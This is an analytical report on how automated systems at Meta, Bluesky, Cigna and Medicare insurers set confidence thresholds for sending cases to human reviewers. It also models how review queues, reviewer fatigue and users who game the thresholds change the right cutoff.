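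The Inspector General recommended that Medicare's administrators regularly collect data on each request, including the type of service and any contractor involved. The administrators neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, and it remained open, with an update due on 7 December 2026. Such data would show a jump like the one in UnitedHealthcare's post-acute denials, which its overall rate had hidden. The data would not show how many unappealed denials were wrong, because someone would have to review a sample of them to find out.

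## What do social media platforms' records show?

Social media platforms usually let software remove posts without human review, whereas health insurers send a request to a person before refusing it on medical grounds. On the platforms, a person becomes involved only if the software's confidence is low or somebody complains, so the most important threshold is the confidence required to remove a post automatically.

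### How a platform routes a post

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses a model to predict whether a post breaks a rule, such as the one against hate speech (Meta, 2022). Separate enforcement software then decides whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people, send it to human reviewers or leave it alone. When a model is new and its confidence is low, reviewers make the final decision and the model learns from it.

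Suppose a review costs $1, removing a harmless post does $10 of harm, and leaving a harmful one up does $50. Under the cost rule, the software should remove a post if the probability of a violation is above 90%, leave it up if the probability is below 2%, and send everything in between to a person.

Now suppose the company raises the removal threshold to 95%. For a post at 92%, the expected cost is $0.80 for removal, $1 for review, and $46 for leaving the post up. The change therefore costs very little if posts between 90% and 95% go to reviewers, but a great deal if they stay up. We learn little from a platform's promise to require more confidence before removing posts until it explains what happens to the posts it no longer removes.

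Demoting a post avoids the choice, takes no reviewer time, and limits the damage a bad post can do. But nobody finds out whether the post was bad, and its author may never notice the penalty.

Meta has both raised and lowered the confidence its software needs to remove content. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes one such change in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the threshold for content from Israel and Gaza, which caught more violations but also removed a lot of legitimate material about the war. In one case, software removed footage of a strike in Gaza and then rejected the user's appeal, both based on a model's score and without a person looking at the post.

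Meta has also sent more posts to human reviewers. After its software deleted a Brazilian breast cancer awareness post for nudity, Meta improved the software's detection of text and other signs of context in such images. Over 30 days in early 2023, this change sent reviewers 2,500 posts that the software would previously have deleted. The Oversight Board doesn't report how many the reviewers left up. That number would show whether the extra reviews were worth their cost.

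### More confidence before removal

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters would need "much higher confidence" before taking content down. For less serious violations, Meta would wait for somebody to report the post before acting. He called this "a tradeoff" and said that Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of items a day and estimated that one or two in every ten removals were wrong, not counting its action against large spam attacks. It reported in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March. It had switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, and in some cases required several layers of review before removal.

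Meta's mistakes halved, but its error rate may not have, because it was also removing much less. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* compares the first quarters of 2024 and 2025. Removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million to 3.4 million, and action against bullying fell from 7.9 million items to 5.1 million. Cancelling half of its removals at random would also have halved Meta's mistakes. The periods compared here differ from those behind the American figure, so these totals can't show how much of the improvement came from better decisions.

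Meta's later figures suggest that the error rate improved modestly at best. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that more than 90% of that quarter's removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. Meta summarised this as about one mistake in ten removals, which is the lower end of its estimate for December 2024. Meta also pointed out that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content, but that percentage is small mainly because people post so much, and 0.1% of 100 billion items is still 100 million.

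Evidence about harmful posts left up is weaker. Meta publishes an estimate, called prevalence, of how much of what people see breaks its rules. In early 2025 prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation. On Facebook it rose slightly for bullying, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and for violent and graphic content, from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise in violent content partly to its work on reducing mistakes, so the trade-off Zuckerberg described appeared in the figures, though it looked small.

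SMEX, a digital rights group, objects that the January changes also affected how Meta assesses violations such as hate speech. If a post no longer breaks a rule, it disappears from the prevalence figure even though people still see it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found a much larger change than Meta did, with hateful comments on Facebook quadrupling since 2025, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*. Different definitions could explain much of the gap between this finding and Meta's.

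Measured prevalence also depends on the reviewers who label the samples. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook had reached 0.19–0.20% by the third quarter of 2025, about three times its level at the end of 2024. Meta attributed that quarter's increase largely to changes in reviewers' training and working methods, which affected how they labelled the samples. The figure fell to 0.15–0.16% in the fourth quarter, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the drop to adjustments to its detection software. An outsider can't separate a change in what people saw from a change in how reviewers judged it.

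Meta has since begun using AI to help measure prevalence. This should allow larger samples, but if the AI that measures violations misses the same kinds of posts as the AI that removes them, the prevalence figure will not include those posts.

### Language models in the review queue

By early 2025 Meta was also using language models to take posts out of reviewers' queues when the models were highly confident that the posts broke no rule. Meta did this to leave reviewers more time for likely violations. But any mistake leaves a harmful post up, and since no reviewer sees the post, nobody records the mistake. Meta's figure for correct removals doesn't include these mistakes either, because it covers only what Meta took down.

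In December 2025 Meta said better models would reduce human review in areas that are easy to automate. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI "over the next few years", especially against scams and illegal content. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta would also rely less on outside companies, such as Accenture, that supply human moderators. According to Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*, Meta employs thousands of these contractors and didn't say how many it would cut. Meta said people would keep a key role in high-risk decisions. It also claimed, according to the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard, that its AI made 60% fewer errors when enforcing rules on adult sexual solicitation.

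The change happened faster than "the next few years" suggests. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models had already taken over about half of all requests for human review at Meta. According to a summary in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, the report added that AI would handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the halfway point to 2025, while a Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), dates it to 2026.

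The newspaper's sources said the change would save billions of dollars a year and help pay for Meta's investment in AI. Meta denied that savings were the reason and cited quality instead. In its tests, language models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. Employees objected that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that Meta lacked adequate measures of their performance, but Meta rejected this criticism.

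Both explanations can be true, since a system can save billions and make fewer mistakes. If the models are more accurate than reviewers, Meta should escalate less. But higher average accuracy doesn't justify replacing reviewers on every kind of post.

Suppose reviewers get 100 out of 1,000 posts wrong and a language model gets 87 wrong, which is 13% fewer. Suppose also that 200 of the posts are hard, and that the model gets 60 of these wrong while reviewers get only 40 wrong. If the model takes the 800 easy posts and people take the 200 hard ones, 67 errors remain, fewer than either would make alone. Whether Meta's posts follow this pattern depends on how accurate its models are on hard posts and whether they can identify those posts, and the published averages don't show either.

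Meta also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark for moderation, so it needed to recheck every threshold.

Appeals could reveal some of the errors if people rather than AI decide them, and the Chinese summary states that human reviewers usually do. But Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported in July that Meta's AI was deleting accounts by mistake and that users could often appeal only to AI. Meta's March 2026 integrity report did not give the share of review requests that still reached a person, so the public can judge progress towards the year-end target only from press reports.

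### A threshold that protects income

Meta earns little from wrongly leaving up an ordinary post, but a dishonest advertiser pays Meta just as an honest one does. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described internal Meta documents in an article that now appears in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to the documents, Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Its software estimated the chance that each advertiser was committing fraud, but Meta banned an advertiser only if that chance was at least 95%. It charged likely fraudsters below that threshold more for their advertisements, to discourage them.

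A 95% threshold for banning advertisers is not too high in itself. Suppose an advertiser pays the platform $2,800, a wrongful ban costs an honest advertiser $1,000, and a fraudulent advertiser costs its victims $9,000. If a person can check an account reliably for $50, the software should ban without a check only when it is more than about 99% certain of fraud, because each wrongful ban costs $3,800 in total. It should send almost all other suspects to the person. The weakness in the arrangement Horwitz describes is that suspects below 95% were charged more but could keep advertising.

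If no check is possible, the platform must choose between banning the advertiser and letting it continue. Let p be the chance of fraud. Counting everybody's costs, the platform should ban when

(1 − p) × 3,800 < p × 9,000,

which is when p is above 0.30. The $2,800 counts as a loss only if the advertiser is honest, because income from a fraud ultimately comes from its victims. A platform that looks only at its own accounts loses the $2,800 either way. If it also feels just a third of the victims' losses, through fines and users who leave, it will ban only when

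2,800 + (1 − p) × 1,000 < p × 3,000,

which is when p is above 0.95. These amounts are invented, and the documents don't explain how Meta arrived at its own 95%. But counting income in this way moves the line from 30% to 95% without any change in the evidence against the advertiser.

Other documents show that in the first half of 2025, Meta did not allow the team that vetted suspicious advertisers to take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of Meta's revenue, or about $135 million. Meta was earning about $7 billion a year from the advertisements with the clearest signs of fraud, so the limit equalled about 4% of six months' income from them. Revenue lost when the team blocked honest advertisements by mistake also counted towards the limit.

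Under such a revenue limit, banning one large advertiser uses up as much of the allowance as banning many small ones. Meta treated large advertisers more leniently. It blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes and stay on the platform. Reuters doesn't establish that the limit caused this difference.

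Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" but declined to provide a newer one. He said that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that charging suspects more had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced Meta's advertising revenue.

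Meta's targets give Stone some support. The company planned to cut the share of revenue from scams and other banned advertisements from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, a far larger cut than 0.15% of revenue would allow. But the manager in charge of the vetting wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails," which suggests at least some staff treated the figure as a limit.

Meta's experience in China is better evidence that the amount of fraud depended on the company's choices as well as its technology. In the second half of 2024, a special team used stricter enforcement to cut banned advertisements from 19% to 9% of Meta's revenue from Chinese advertisers. Meta then disbanded the team and dropped other measures that had worked in tests. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts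 everywhere.

Meta reported in March 2026 that it had removed more than 159 million scam advertisements during 2025, 92% of them before anyone complained. The total doesn't show how many advertisements kept running from advertisers that Meta suspected of fraud with less than 95% certainty.

### Bluesky's public record

Outsiders know about Meta's 95% threshold only because somebody leaked it. Bluesky, a smaller social network with nearly 40 million users, publishes a record of the labels that its moderation service attaches to posts. Depending on the label, users' apps hide the post, put a warning on it or show it as normal. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) used 10.6 million labels from 2025 to work out which decisions involved people.

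They measured the delay between a post and its label, on the assumption that software labels posts within seconds and that people take hours or days. They also judged 1,000 labelled posts themselves to see how often they agreed that the post was harmful:

| Label | Median delay | Researchers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 5.5 seconds | 100% |
| Self-harm | 10.2 seconds | 92% |
| Graphic media | 4.9 seconds | 80% |
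| Threat | 10.8 days | 89% |
| Intolerant | 13.0 days | 67% |
| Rude | 8.4 days | 51% |

Delay is a rough guide to human involvement, because a post may wait for days before anyone reports it and the delay doesn't measure how long a moderator looked at it. Bluesky's report for 2025 largely confirms the pattern, since it says that people applied the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats. The low agreement on rude posts doesn't prove that moderators were careless, because nearly all of those posts were replies and the researchers judged them without seeing the conversation.

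Bluesky failed to label harmful posts far more often than it labelled posts wrongly. Singh and colleagues judged 27 of 1,000 randomly chosen posts to be harmful, and Bluesky had labelled only six of them, or 22%. With so few harmful posts in the sample, the true share labelled could be about 10% to 40%. All six had automated labels. Another 17 of the 27 belonged to categories that human moderators handle, and Bluesky had labelled none of those. Moderators mostly see posts that users report, so more careful moderators would do little about posts that nobody reports.

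The researchers could also examine the thresholds, because Bluesky has published the code that turns a model's scores into labels. For example, a self-harm score of at least 0.96 triggers the self-harm label. The researchers took 336 images that Bluesky had labelled and found the most similar unlabelled image for each. The published rules flagged 47 of these unlabelled images. Two researchers reviewed the other 289 and agreed that 36 were harmful.

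Of those 36, 22 had a relevant score between 0.55 and the threshold. The other 14 showed things for which the code had no rule at any score. The code does nothing with scores just below a threshold, so it treats a post that scores 0.89 for sexual activity the same as one that scores 0.10. Sending those posts to a moderator would give Bluesky the middle band that its automated rules lack.

Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how many harmless posts have the same scores. If the band held 22 harmful posts and 30 harmless ones, a moderator would find a violation in about two out of five posts. With 2,000 harmless ones, it would be about one in a hundred. The 22 near misses alone don't prove that Bluesky's thresholds are too high.

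Bluesky's published rules may differ slightly from the ones it uses. They gave a different result from Bluesky's actual labels on 72 of the 672 images, flagging 47 that Bluesky had not labelled and not flagging 25 that it had. Bluesky may have changed the code since releasing it in 2024, and the researchers had access to a different version of the scoring model. Publishing a threshold helps outsiders only if they can also confirm that the platform applies it.

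### Missing figures near the line

Few platforms publish their thresholds, and fewer publish the error rate just above or below them. Meta's 90% accuracy figure is an average over all removals, so accuracy near the threshold could be much lower. At 90% accuracy, 1,000 removals include 100 mistakes. If 800 of those removals are obvious cases with a 1% error rate, they account for only 8 of the mistakes. The other 92 are among the remaining 200 removals, which gives those an error rate of 46%.

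European law requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions, but Singh and colleagues note that the most common reason given in the EU's public database is an uninformative "other violation" of the platform's terms.

The Oversight Board recommends regular audits, access to data for outside researchers, and telling users whether a person or a machine removed their post. It also wants platforms to check accuracy separately for the languages and groups most at risk, since software that does well on average may still fail on satire or coded language. In one of its cases, even a basic check could have caught a mistake. A reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of banned images, and Meta's software then removed copies of it across the platform. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the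 case.

After Meta's announcement in March 2026, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the possible gains in accuracy and language coverage. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, they asked Meta to audit the new models' actual performance, publish its test results and accept independent oversight, which they offered to provide. They didn't ask for the thresholds or for error rates near them, so Meta could meet the request for test results by publishing another average.

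## Does a case passed to a human get a real review?

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. On paper, a human decided every case. An escalation rate counts every case that reaches a person, even if that person barely looks at it.

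### Cigna's rapid sign-offs

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), checks bills for treatment that patients have already had. It compares each procedure with a list of the illnesses for which Cigna accepts it and sends mismatches to a company doctor. Former Cigna doctors said they signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said. Another doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months. Cigna's monthly scorecards showed how fast each doctor cleared these cases. Like naviHealth's 1% target, that speed doesn't measure whether the decisions were right.

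300,000 refusals take 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each. Spending five minutes on each would take 25,000 hours, which is about two months of full-time work for 75 doctors.

Cutting most of the review made it worthwhile to refuse small claims. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, in which a nurse and then a doctor look at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was cheaper to pay many small bills. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, and it went on to add it. It expected to refuse over 17,800 claims a year for the test and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per claim. Ordinary reviews at $200 each would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the expected savings.

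Few patients were likely to appeal. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal, and the figure is roughly 0.2% of denied claims according to a complaint quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. But congressional committee figures reported by ProPublica show that patients appealed about one in five prior authorization refusals in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, and about 80% of the appealed refusals were reversed. People may be more likely to appeal when they still need a treatment than when they are disputing a bill for a few hundred dollars.

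### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna disputes this account. Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payments to doctors for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. In court, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), its lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not offer another. They said doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal.

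A doctor might be able to check fifty identical mismatches at a glance, since the codes and the policy would be the same for each. But that check would only confirm that the software applied the list correctly, and wouldn't identify a patient for whom the list is wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed the vitamin D deficiency his doctor suspected. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled the company seven months after the test.

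Cigna members in California sued the insurer in 2023, arguing that state law requires a licensed physician, rather than a computer, to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. In March 2025 the judge dismissed their claim for benefits under their health plans but allowed some of them to pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and both sides were still questioning witnesses. Two named plaintiffs remained, and a similar case was under way in Connecticut. The parties proposed giving the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to seek permission to represent all affected members. The time doctors spent on each claim was still in dispute, and the existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027.

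### What an empty review costs

Suppose the examiners at the insurer from the earlier examples start accepting whatever the system suggests. The threshold stays at 0.90 and the system still escalates 2,000 of its 10,000 claims:

| | Careful review | Signature only |
|---|---|---|
| Claims escalated | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Coverage | 80% | 80% |
| Selective risk | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Errors among escalated claims | 0 | 550 |
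| Cost of reviews | $40,000 | almost nothing |
| Cost of all errors | $40,000 | $150,000 |
| **Total cost** | **$80,000** | **about $150,000** |

The first three rows are identical, but the insurer might as well have escalated nothing.

Partial deference also reduces the value of escalation. Let a be the share of escalated cases in which the reviewer accepts the system's suggestion without checking it. If this happens equally often for right and wrong suggestions, escalation is worthwhile only when

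r < (1 − a) × (1 − p) × w,

so the best threshold falls to 1 − r/((1 − a) × w). With a $20 review and a $200 error, it drops from 0.90 to 0.80 if reviewers wave through half the cases. If they wave through 90%, it drops to zero, because only one $20 review in ten does anything. The insurer would do better to fix the reviews than to use that lower threshold.

### How the queue raises the price of a review

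Reviewers can become careless even if nobody tells them to hurry, because the waiting time grows very quickly as they approach full capacity. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for one server and randomly timed arrivals:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × S.

Here ρ is utilisation, the share of time the reviewer is busy, S is the average review time, and c² measures how much review times vary. In the simplest version, the M/M/1 queue, review times follow an exponential distribution and c² is 1. The average wait is then four times the average review time at 80% utilisation and 19 times at 95%.

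Suppose the insurer has five examiners, each with a separate queue, and a review takes 20 minutes. At 2,000 claims a month they are busy about 80% of the time. At 2,375 claims they are busy 95% of the time, which leaves each examiner only three spare minutes an hour to catch up after a busy spell. Each extra claim in the regular flow also delays the claims behind it. If a 40-hour working week of waiting costs a claimant $10, as in the earlier example, an hour costs 25 cents:

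| | 80% utilisation | 95% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 1 hour 20 minutes | 6 hours 20 minutes |
| Delay one extra claim causes to others | 6 hours 40 minutes | 126 hours 40 minutes |
| Full cost of one more review | $22 | $53 |
| Best threshold at that cost | 0.89 | 0.73 |

A 19% increase in claims makes the average wait almost five times as long. It also makes claims at 0.80 too expensive to review, since automating one costs only $40 in expected errors. As the system goes back to automating those claims, the queue shortens and the best threshold rises again.

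Giving the five examiners one shared queue would cut the average waits to about 11 and 70 minutes, and the delay caused by one extra claim at 95% utilisation by about four-fifths. The insurer should therefore pool its examiners before it lowers its threshold.

Tools that speed up the typical review can still lengthen the queue, so average handling time is not enough to plan staffing. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's numerical examples, which uses invented figures, people take an hour per task with little variation. With AI drafts they average 51 minutes, but some mistakes slip through and cause hours of extra work. When 0.6 tasks arrive per hour, the queueing formula gives an average wait of 50 minutes without AI and 60 minutes with it. AI shortens the queue only above about 0.76 tasks an hour, where the manual team is close to overload.

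### Letting the queue move the threshold

If the cost of a review changes with the queue, the threshold should change too. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, prove that the best threshold is 1 − M/w, where M is the cost of a review plus the cost of the future congestion it causes. This is the ordinary cost rule with r replaced by M, which changes with the queue. They tested a learning version of the rule with Qwen language models on mathematics and medical questions. Accounting for the queue brought no benefit when experts could clear each question before the next arrived, but it helped a great deal when they were slower. They assume experts are always right.

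Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study a harder version, in which the software also chooses which post a reviewer sees next. They cite Facebook's figures for spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. Their rule sends a post to review when the harm a review could prevent exceeds the estimated harm from delay, which is based on the number of similar posts already waiting. It also favours posts whose true harm is hard to predict over posts that merely score near the cutoff.

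They prove that the rule's extra loss, compared with an idealised benchmark that has the same reviewing capacity, grows at most with the square root of how long a post stays relevant. With only software or only people, the loss can grow in direct proportion to that time. If posts stayed relevant for 100 times as long, the limit on the rule's extra loss would rise tenfold, while the loss from using only software or only people could rise a hundredfold. In their simulations, the rule also did substantially better than rules that ignore congestion. But they assume that reviewers always see a post's true harm, and the software learns from their decisions. If reviewers only confirmed the software's guesses, it would learn to treat its own mistakes as correct.

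Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, add periods in which the model becomes less reliable. They conclude that a system should escalate less as the backlog grows. The argument is loose at one step, but the result is standard in queueing theory. They also prove that the system should escalate more when the model deteriorates, if the immediate rise in error costs outweighs the extra congestion. A third result is that if safety requires sending reviewers more cases than they can handle in the long run, no threshold can keep both the queue and the risk under control.

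They simulated a content moderation system with ten tasks a minute and five reviewers:

| | Fixed threshold | Adjusts to the queue | Adjusts to the queue and to drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 58.37 | 27.00 | 26.05 |
| Average tasks waiting or under review | 0.22 | 5.78 | 6.14 |
| Severe error rate | 40.85% | 4.65% | 2.54% |

The fixed threshold is a weak baseline. The queue held so few tasks that the threshold must have escalated only about 3% of them, although the reviewers could have handled at least 60%. At the costs Wang and Rachev give, a fixed threshold that escalated about 42% of tasks would cost little more than a third as much as escalating none. The first column therefore reflects a badly placed threshold more than any general weakness of fixed thresholds.

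The other two columns are a fairer comparison. Detecting the drift lowered the total cost by only 3.5% but cut severe errors almost in half. However, drift in the simulation lasted five minutes on average, and the system detected it immediately. Wang and Rachev note that replacing a faulty model can take hours to weeks, and a queue that can handle five minutes of drift could not handle two weeks of it. They also assume that reviewers never make mistakes, however long the queue gets.

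### When reviewers check less

Bartolucci and Vivo drop the assumption of perfect review. In their model, a reviewer sees warning signs in an AI draft, estimates the chance π that it contains an error, and decides how long to check it. An undetected error costs K, checking removes errors at rate κ, and θ is the cost of reviewer time, including the delay to everyone else. The best policy is to check a draft only if

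π > θ/(κ × K).

In the model, a longer queue raises θ, so the reviewer skips more drafts and spends less time on the rest, even if they aren't lazy.

They then worked through an example in which risky drafts become more common. Those drafts need more checking, which lengthens the queue and triples θ. Checking now begins at a 32.9% chance of error, up from 10.6%. A draft with a 30% chance of error used to get about 31 minutes of checking and now gets none. For a draft at 50%, checking falls from 46 minutes to 13.

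Under the formula, the reviewer also stops checking when the remaining chance of error reaches the same limit, so a checked draft still has a 32.9% chance of containing an error, up from 10.6%. The records would show a completed review in both cases. These figures are an illustration, not workplace data, and the calculation assumes that errors are accidental, although users can also flood a queue on purpose.

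The policy depends on an accurate figure for K. If an employer counts only half the harm of an error, its reviewers will ignore drafts with up to twice the risk, given the same cost of time. Leaving out other people's losses can therefore lower the quality of reviews as well as their number.

### Tired reviewers and deferential ones

People also get worse at the same task over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. That is an increase from 173 to 283 false alarms per 1,000 healthy patients. The figures don't show whether the radiologists missed more cancers.

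Mou and colleagues also found nine people whose accuracy at labelling simple pictures fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session, even though they had passed the attention checks. The researchers were looking for people whose accuracy had declined, so the finding shows that large drops happen but not how common they are.

One remedy is for the system to track whether the reviewer's recent decisions were correct, and to decide more cases itself when the reviewer is doing badly. In tests on pictures, chest X-rays and hate speech, this consistently beat methods that treat a reviewer's accuracy as constant. The reviewers in these tests were simulated, with some of their declines in accuracy copied from real people. The method also needs somebody to check the reviewer's decisions soon enough for the system to use the results, which an overloaded department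 may not manage. A break or a shorter shift might work better than a more sophisticated routing rule, because software that takes over from a tired reviewer may be unsure of the case too.

Even a well-rested reviewer can accept a machine's suggestion too readily, a tendency called automation bias. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) reviews research on it. Trust in AI is a major cause, and showing people explanations has often failed to reduce the bias. Reviewers also check less when errors are rare, so a more accurate system's remaining errors can be harder to catch.

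Time pressure changes decisions even without AI. Naito cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, which were weaker on average. At Cigna, by contrast, the quick decision was to refuse. Hurried reviewers may choose whichever decision takes the least work, so the design of the form or screen can matter as much as the threshold. A busy doctor has a reason to approve a refusal if that takes one click and overturning it requires a written explanation.

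### A surge or a shortage?

An organisation with a full queue can be right to escalate less for a while. The insurer's five examiners can handle 2,500 claims a month and normally receive 2,000. If a storm leaves them with a backlog of 1,000, they need two months to clear it at the normal threshold, and the waiting costs claimants about $43,000. If the insurer lowers the threshold to 0.75, the system takes over the claims at 0.80 and the examiners clear the backlog in about 20 days. Waiting then costs about $14,000, and the extra errors cost about $13,000 after subtracting the savings on reviews, so the temporary change saves roughly $16,000.

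If the insurer leaves the threshold at 0.75 after the backlog has cleared, it loses $20,000 a month compared with 0.90. It should therefore record the size of the backlog, the old and new thresholds, the claims that went without review, and when it will restore the old threshold. Once the examiners have time, they can review a sample of those claims and correct some of the mistakes.

Understaffing looks the same on a busy day, but it doesn't go away. Suppose the business grows until 3,000 claims a month need review, and the insurer hires nobody. The system must then decide 500 of them alone every month. If these are claims at 0.80, where each review saves $20 more than it costs, not hiring wastes $10,000 a month. Wang and Rachev's third result covers this situation, and they advise managers in it to stop adjusting thresholds and either hire people or accept fewer cases.

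Naito argues that hiring reviewers can't keep up with submissions where anyone can submit material and AI makes it easy to produce. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers absorbs only 2.6 years of growth. He proposes limiting how much material enters review, although he describes his capacity model as an uncalibrated hypothesis. The argument may fit patent offices, courts and scientific journals, but an insurer with stable membership can't use it as an excuse, because its claims are largely predictable and it can hire in advance.

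## How do users learn to steer around the threshold?

The queue calculations took the incoming claims as given. In practice, claimants, clinics and advertisers choose what they submit and learn from what happens to it. Once they know roughly where the threshold is, an accurate system can start making mistakes even though nobody has changed it.

### What outcomes give away

An insurer that never publishes its threshold still reveals something about it with each decision, because nobody read a bill that was paid within minutes, while somebody probably read one that took a week. Singh and colleagues used delay in the same way to work out which labels on Bluesky came from people.

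A claimant learns little from one outcome, but a clinic that sends the insurer thousands of bills a year can compare the ones that went straight through with the ones that didn't. Billing consultants serve many clinics, staff change jobs, and claimants swap stories online, so what they learn spreads, mostly among people who submit often.

How people exploit the threshold depends on what they want. A clinic with weak claims that the system would pay wants to avoid review, so it keeps those claims on the automatic side of the threshold. An applicant whom the system would refuse may want a human reviewer, if humans are more lenient. Someone else may gain by filling the reviewers' queue so that other cases get less attention. Escalating more cases helps against people who avoid review, but it also helps those who want a lenient reviewer and leaves less spare capacity if someone floods the queue.

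### A model in which users respond

*When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) adds escalation to strategic classification, the study of decision rules that people try to satisfy by changing how they appear. The operator announces its rule first, and users then respond to it.

In the worked case, users' true merits are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and those above zero deserve approval. The system sees only each user's apparent merit. Users can raise it, but approval is never worth raising it by more than K. The system approves at an apparent merit of T or more, refuses at −T or less, and escalates everything in between. If nobody raised their apparent merit, the system would never err, so T should be zero.

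Now let K be 1. Everyone with a true merit between T − 1 and T can reach T, so they shift to exactly T and the system approves them. The rest gain nothing by shifting and show their true merit. Two groups matter to the operator:

- If T is below 1, users between T − 1 and 0 get a wrong approval. They make up (1 − T)/4 of all cases.
- If T is above 0.5, the system escalates users between −T and T − 1. They make up (2T − 1)/4 of all cases.

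With an error costing 1 and an escalation costing c, the results are:

| T | Escalated | Wrongly approved | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 12.5% | 0.125 |
| 0.75 | 12.5% | 6.25% | 0.0625 + 0.125c |
| 1 | 25% | 0% | 0.25c |
| 1.25 | 37.5% | 0% | 0.375c |

Raising T from 0 to 0.5 prevents some wrong approvals without escalating anyone, because the wider band puts approval out of reach for some undeserving users and nobody remains inside it. Between 0.5 and 1, each increase escalates two users for every wrong approval it prevents, because the system would have correctly refused one of them without review. The increase is worthwhile only if two escalations cost less than one wrong approval, which means c is below one half. The best T is then 1, with 25% of cases escalated and no wrong approvals. If c is above one half, the best T is 0.5, with no escalations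 and 12.5% of cases wrongly approved. Raising T above 1 only adds reviews.

### How cost pressure lets the users in

A user with a true merit of −0.3 has no reason to exaggerate a claim at T = 1, because approval is out of reach, but it comes within reach if the threshold drops to T = 0.5. Lowering the threshold therefore lets through doubtful cases that were already there and also gives undeserving users a reason to exaggerate.

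Suppose a review costs $20 and a wrong approval does $200 of harm. An escalation then costs a tenth as much as an error, T should be 1, and reviews for 1,000 cases cost $5,000. If the operator also counts a $20 penalty for each escalation and only a quarter of the harm from each error, as in the distortion described earlier, an escalation appears to cost $40 and an error $50. Lowering T to 0.5 then reduces the operator's apparent cost from $10,000 to $6,250, while the true cost rises from $5,000 to $25,000.

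The reports would look excellent, because no case is doubtful any more. A quarter of all users show an apparent merit of exactly 0.5, and half of those users don't deserve approval. The error rate is therefore 50% just above the line, although it is 12.5% across all cases.

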